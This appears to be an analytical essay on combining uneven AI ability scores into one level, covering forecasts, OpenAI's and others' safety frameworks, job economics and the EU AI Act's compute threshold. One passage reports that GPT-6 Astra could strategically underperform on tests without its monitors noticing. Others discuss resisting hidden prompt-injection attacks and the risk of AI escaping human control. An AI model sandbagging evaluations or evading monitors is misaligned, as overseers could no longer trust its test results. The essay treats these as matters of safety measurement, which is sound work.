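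One of the three conferences in the 2018 survey was devoted to human-level AI. Its attendees gave dates about half as far away as other respondents did for the 90% and 99% thresholds, after adjusting for occupation, region and gender (and assuming that the published coefficients use natural logarithms). Lowering the threshold from 99% to 90% also halved the median number of years forecast, so the choice of conference mattered about as much as the choice of threshold.

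Forecasters who share a definition can also disagree. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected the Automated Coder in mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected it in mid-2030. The Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the conditions of Metaculus's "general" question, but its expected date is 2036, compared with 2032 on Metaculus. Part of that difference may arise because Manifold's figure is a mean, which a few very late possibilities can raise.

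Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This favours the earlier dates in the table, though groups that forecast 18 months of progress well may not be as accurate about every occupation.

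Forecasts for the same milestone can change greatly depending on when they are made. Metaculus's forecast for its "weakly general" question moved from 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 by 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By July 2026, after that date had passed, the forecast was September 2027.

Some of that movement may reflect a change in who was forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) makes this point about group forecasts in general and follows individuals instead. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. But repeated forecasts from the same people are noisy too. In the 2019 survey, a small group who had also answered the earlier AI Impacts survey moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

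**How good the AI must be.** The 2018 survey asked about a typical human, the Institute about the 90th percentile and the AI Futures Project about top experts. None of them asked forecasters for dates at two skill levels across the same range of tasks, so their results can't show how many years a higher standard adds to a forecast.

Forecasts can also depend on conditions other than ability, such as cost, commercial release, public agreement and policy. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made the forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explicitly conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They admit that it had previously been unclear whether they were allowing for a government slowdown, and that some of them had been leaving it out. A reader who expects such a slowdown should add time to these dates under any breadth rule.

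The 2018 survey is therefore the only one of these studies that changes the required share of tasks and holds the rest fixed. Raising the requirement from 50% to 90% of tasks adds 15 years to its forecast, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 25, for a total of 40. These figures reflect the expectations of people who thought AI would be able to do half of all paid tasks in ten years.

Forecasters with shorter timelines would probably give smaller gaps. In the 2018 survey, the median wait grew 2.5-fold from 50% to 90% of tasks and doubled from there to 99%. If those ratios still held, someone who now expects AI to do half of paid tasks within 4 years would expect 90% in 10 years and 99% in 20. But the ratios may not hold. If the AI Futures Project is right that automated research will speed up everything after it, the last tasks could follow the first half within a few years. If robotics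 or long-term memory progresses slowly even with that help, the last tasks may take about as long as the 2018 respondents expected.

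## Matching the rule to what the level is used for

People usually ask for a level because they have something to decide. A safety team has to decide whether to release a model, an employer whether to keep hiring, and a regulator which companies to regulate. These decisions depend on different parts of the same profile, as GPT-5's ten scores show:

| Question | Rule that fits | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|
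| How much of a mixed pile of one-ability tasks can it do? | Mean | 57 |
| Can it do written work that takes knowledge, reading and reasoning? | Minimum of those three domains | 70 |
| Can it work alone on projects that use every ability? | Minimum of all ten | 0 |
| Is any one ability strong enough to be dangerous? | Maximum | 100, the top of the scale |

The last result is useless to a safety team because the scale stops at the abilities of a well-educated adult, and the team needs to know how far beyond that a model can go. So what the level is used for affects the choice of scale as well as the choice of rule.

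### The highest score, for danger

A model that can break into a power grid is dangerous even if it can't count coffee mugs. Averaging would let the harmless weakness offset the dangerous strength, so the natural rule is the maximum:

danger level = max(*ℓ*₁, …, *ℓ*ₙ)

where each *ℓ* is the level in one category of harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) worked much like this. OpenAI would grade a model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would do this once before adding safeguards and once after. It promised to release only models graded Medium or below after safeguards, and to keep developing only those at High or below. A rise in any one category was enough to trigger these commitments, because abilities don't necessarily improve at the same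 rate.

Suppose a model is Critical in one category and Low in the other three. If Low counts as 1, Medium as 2 and Critical as 4, the mean is 1.75, which is below Medium, so an averaging rule would allow the model's release. Under OpenAI's rule, development would have to stop until safeguards brought the Critical grade down.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded models in four risk categories but did not define an overall score. The highest grade determined whether OpenAI had to act. OpenAI kept the four grades separate so that it could choose safeguards for the category concerned and avoid broader, more disruptive measures. The news summary *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes a model's score as its highest risk level in any category, and Zvi reads the framework the same way in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and approves. Although OpenAI defined no such score, this is a fair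 account of how its commitments worked.

The same logic applied inside each category. A model could be rated Critical for weapons in any of three ways, such as enabling anyone to create a known threat. OpenAI also planned to test versions of the model tuned for each kind of misuse, so the grade would reflect the worst case it knew of.

OpenAI has since simplified the scheme. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company dropped the Low and Medium grades and kept High and Critical. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three tracked categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is no longer among them. A model rated High only for persuasion would have needed safeguards under the first version but not under the second, so a maximum depends on the list of categories just as a minimum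 does. (The separate OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, does include harmful manipulation.)

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far of one ability setting the level. On August 7, 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. In September it released Astra with stronger safeguards, as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Yet the model fell short of every provisional mark for Critical on four current biology tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

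| What the model had to predict | Astra's better result | Mark for Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells will package properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations a virus and its host will develop next (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Even a rule about a single ability needs a breadth threshold. In 2023, one of the two ways a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Taken literally, this meant that a model that failed on one project couldn't qualify that way. The current wording is "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model can fail on some systems and still qualify, though the wording is more specific about how well defended the targets must be.

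Anthropic's first safety policy also tied specific capability levels to required safeguards, and the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under an older version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that had passed a capability threshold could be deployed only with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version makes risk reports central and moves its notes on the safety levels to an appendix. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels for separate areas of risk. Morris and colleagues describe all three companies' frameworks as looking for spikes in dangerous abilities.

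One objection to using the maximum is that it exaggerates. If a harmless model takes ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The same problem makes a minimum too low when there are many tests. False alarms seem tolerable if they lead to closer testing, but much less so if they halt a company's work.

A more serious objection is that harm usually takes several skills. Morris and colleagues point out that planning a biological attack or carrying out a cyberattack rarely relies on one narrow ability. The maximum should then apply to harms rather than skills, with the weakest necessary skill limiting each harm:

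danger = max over harms ( min over the skills that harm needs )

Suppose an attack needs coding, knowledge of the target and long-term planning, and a model scores 90, 80 and 20 on them. If the model acts alone, its 20 for planning limits the danger. If a criminal who plans well uses the model, the limit becomes its 80 for knowledge of the target. Peaks therefore matter more for misuse, while the lowest score matters more for what a system might do by itself. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest that a very uneven system may pose less risk of escaping human control, because it still depends on people to fill its gaps. They would track both the peaks and the lowest score, and treat a rise in the lowest score as a warning that new peaks are more likely.

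OpenAI's thresholds partly account for this by describing complete tasks, such as planning and executing an attack from start to finish, which a model can't do through coding skill alone.

### Whole jobs and parts of jobs

The economist Michael Kremer gave the weakest-link argument an economic form in 1993. His "O-ring" theory takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, a product requires *n* tasks, and *q*ᵢ is the share of the product's value that survives task *i*:

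output = *V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *V* is the output if every task goes perfectly. With ten tasks at 99%, about 90% of the value survives. If one of the ten drops to zero, nothing does.

Multiplying the task scores ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean, which can differ from the order given by the minimum. Three tasks at 80% preserve 51% of the value, while tasks at 60%, 100% and 100% preserve 60% despite their lower minimum.

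Under the formula, automating most of a job can also make the remaining human work more valuable. Suppose a person can raise the quality of the last task from 50% to 100%. If the other tasks together preserve half the value, that improvement adds 25% of *V*. If AI raises the share they preserve to 90%, the same improvement adds 45%. A skill that AI lacks can therefore protect a job, at least while people are needed to supply it.

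But an employer may need fewer workers even if AI can't do anyone's whole job. Suppose a job consists of eight one-hour tasks, and AI can do six of them. If the worker needs 15 minutes to explain and check each of the six, the day's work takes two hours of human tasks plus an hour and a half of supervision, or 3.5 hours. An office of 16 such workers could do the same work with 7. A minimum rule applied to each job would give the AI no credit because it can't do two of the tasks, even though the office would need nine fewer people unless demand grew.

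If explaining and checking took an hour per task, the office would save nothing. The savings depend on how easily the work can be divided. A bookkeeper can hand over the data entry and keep the phone calls, but remembering what a client said in March is much harder to separate out, because every task depends on such details. A gap in long-term memory could therefore block far more jobs than a gap in hearing, even though each is one domain in ten.

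Two systems that can do the same share of paid work can also affect employment differently. One might do three-quarters of the tasks in every job, while another might do every task in three-quarters of jobs. The first leaves everyone with some work that AI can't do, but the second could eliminate whole occupations. The overall share is the same for both, so anyone forecasting job losses needs the share for each occupation.

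Morris and colleagues hypothesize that jagged systems are more likely to complement workers, who keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. They think smoother systems might have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people for the quality they deliver, and then replace workers quickly and wholesale. The office example suggests a limit to the first claim, because a jagged system can complement the workers who remain and still reduce how many remain. Morris and colleagues also expect some sectors to face replacement before AI reaches the higher levels of AGI, provided its floor is high enough, perhaps at Competent, and its spikes match what those sectors need.

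### Work that nobody checks

A supervisor who knows a system's weak spots can work around them. Suppose a system answers 1,000 customer requests a month. It gets 99.9% right on 980 ordinary requests but only 10% on 20 unusual ones, such as disputed inheritances. Its average is 98.1%, but 18 of its 19 expected failures come from those 20 requests. If the supervisor routes them to a person, the system's expected failures drop to about one a month.

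For unsupervised work, the floor matters more than the average, but only across the abilities the work requires. A system that answers letters doesn't need to hear, for example. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model could decline a task it is weak at and recommend another model. A tester should then score a sensible refusal differently from a confident mistake, a difference lost in the raw minimum. Morris and colleagues also warn that impressive peaks can lead users to overestimate the floor. A user who has just watched a model prove a theorem may not think to check its reading of a bar chart.

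The case for the floor is strongest when someone is looking for the weak spot. Attackers, unlike customers, choose their requests to make a system fail. In one of its safety tests, OpenAI measured how often models resist instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks and its predecessor 96.23%. This difference grows over repeated attacks. If attacks succeeded independently, Astra would have an 81% chance of resisting all of 100 attacks, and its predecessor about 2%.

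The same document uses opposite rules for abilities and safeguards. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, Astra gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts achieves complete control. On a test of resisting persistent misuse, it gets credit only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. These rules are consistent because an attacker needs to succeed only once, so a dangerous ability should be measured by the best attempt and a defence by the worst.

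### A legal line based on computing power

Companies need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. This definition resembles a coverage rule, with "competently" as the depth cut-off and "a wide range" as the breadth threshold, but the Act doesn't give a number for either.

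In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission filled the gap with two criteria that are easier to check than breadth. A model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The training threshold is based on the AI Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as significantly general. The Commission judged that training such a model takes roughly 10²³ operations.

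Neither condition would work well alone. A chess program or a weather model could exceed the threshold tenfold and still be narrow. The output condition excludes those cases, on the reasoning that a system able to produce language can use it for many purposes. Meeting both conditions only creates a presumption that a model fits the definition. A model trained solely to transcribe speech might meet both and still fall outside the definition because it does only one kind of task, and an unusually general model below the threshold can fall inside.

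A rule can use training compute as a stand-in for generality because a developer can estimate compute before training ends, and two developers who do the same calculation will get the same answer. A breadth score would require an agreed list of tasks, and even careful lists can differ widely, as the ten-domain test and DeepMind's ten faculties do. Companies would also have a reason to score badly. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform strategically on tests, could do so without its monitors noticing. Training compute is harder to fake, though not impossible.

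The main drawback of a compute threshold is that it measures effort rather than ability. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given breadth, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models unless the Commission lowers it or relies on the exceptions. The crude test is easier to defend because the basic duties are fairly modest, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. The duties are heavier for models that might pose "systemic risk". For these, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, but it also lets the Commission consider other evidence, including benchmark results and the number of tasks a model can do without further training. The Commission can therefore take measured breadth into account when deciding whether the heavier duties apply.

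### Keeping the profile

If each use needs its own rule, perhaps assessors should publish only the separate scores. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators come close to this, rating AI on nine five-level scales with no overall level. The scales are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge with learning and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. The OECD calls them a beta version, and its ratings cover models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

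Each of the nine scales covers several abilities, which still have to be combined. The language scale has six dimensions, including meaning, reasoning and the number of languages. The OECD put the leading language models of the time at "roughly" level 3, although they were excellent at retrieving knowledge and struggled with reasoning and learning. This rating looks like an informal average by experts.

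A single level can hide differences in ability. On the social interaction scale, GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2, but one would rarely be a substitute for the other. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity. AIBO has a body, a basic identity and some social perception, but is worse at solving social problems.

On its problem-solving scale, the OECD places language models at level 3 for handling problems stated in everyday language, but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they can deal with. Giving both ratings is more informative than calling the models level 2, especially since level 2 already includes specialised planning programs that outperform people in well-defined domains such as logistics. Higher levels on this scale mean harder kinds of problem, so a program can be superhuman at an easier kind without moving up.

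Another option is to publish a second number beside the level, such as the jaggedness index *J*, the standard deviation of a model's clipped *z*-scores. With only two tasks, as in the earlier comparison of Gemini models on mathematics and puzzles, the index is half the distance between the two scores. A model with the two scores swapped, strong on the puzzles and weak on mathematics, would have the same mean and the same index, so a buyer would still have to check the profile to find the weak spot.

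A lower index isn't always better, either. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score had risen from 1.99 to 3 with no change on the puzzles, the index would have increased from 1.50 to 2.01, although the model had only improved. Morris and colleagues propose the index as a companion to a level, and in that role it can do something useful. A standard inequality puts a limit on how bad the weakest of *N* scores can be:

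lowest score ≥ mean − *J* × √(*N* − 1)

With ten tasks, a mean of 1 and an index of 0.3, no score can be below 0.1, so the model is above the human average on every task tested. With an index of 0.5, the weakest score could be as low as −0.5. The published mean and index can therefore guarantee that every score is above the human average only when the scores are even enough.

### Generality as reliability on easy tasks

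A different second number is based on the difficulty of tasks instead of their subject. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that an average can't distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest. They favour a measure from 2021 that separates how capable a system is from how general it is.

Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. If *H* is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, the 2021 measure defines

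spread = √( Ψ (2*H* − Ψ) ), and generality = 1 / spread

A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has an average solved difficulty of exactly half its capability. Its spread is then zero and its generality is infinite. Successes on hard tasks combined with failures on easy ones increase the spread. Here are four invented systems, with difficulty running from 0 to 10:

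| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Everything up to 3, and everything from 8 to 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Everything up to 2 | 2 | 0 | infinite |

The first three would have the same average. The fourth is much less capable but perfectly general, like an assistant who can be trusted with any simple errand. Its generality suits unsupervised use because a person who knows how hard a task is can predict whether the system will manage it.

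(The formula that Dhar and colleagues print is different. It measures the ordinary dispersion of successes around their average difficulty, and by that version the fourth system is about four times as general as the first. A flawless system would lose generality simply by becoming able to do harder tasks, which defeats the purpose of separating the two quantities.)

The level now depends on the difficulty scale instead of the list of domains. Remembering last week's conversation is easy for people, so on a human scale of difficulty, a model that can't do it fails an easy task and loses generality. On a scale fitted to AI models' own results, like Epoch's, the same failure barely lowers its generality. Some tasks have a natural measure of difficulty, such as the size of a maze or the number of items to remember, but no one has one that covers both mazes and tax returns.

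### The case for a single line

People can't act on a profile alone when they need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to release a model, whether a contract pays out, or how a forecasting question resolves. Any such decision divides the possible profiles into two groups, and that division is an aggregation rule whether or not anyone writes it down. Publishing only the profile leaves each reader to choose the rule. Some will average the scores by eye, and others will remember the most impressive one. Morris and colleagues concede that information about jaggedness might confuse users more than it helps them.

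This is right about decisions, but it supports a separate threshold for each decision rather than a single threshold for everything. A firm that buys a system to process invoices can write its own threshold into the contract, such as 98% correct on a sample of its invoices and no errors on payments above a certain sum. That is a coverage rule with a veto, and the firm can apply it without knowing whether the system is a Competent AGI. Forecasters can ask about several thresholds at once, as the 2018 survey did.

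A shared threshold is worth more when many parties have to rely on it and can't negotiate their own. Competing developers need to know in advance which models the law covers, and the public needs some way to tell whether a company has kept a safety promise. Here, a crude threshold that everyone can check may be better than a subtle one that each company interprets for itself. The threshold still has to be open to revision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its framework, less than three years after the first version.

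A label made for one purpose may be misused for another. In the AI Act, "general-purpose" determines which duties apply to a developer, and a customer who took it as a promise of competence could be badly disappointed. A "Critical" rating in cybersecurity means OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards, but it is weak evidence that Astra could do a biologist's work.
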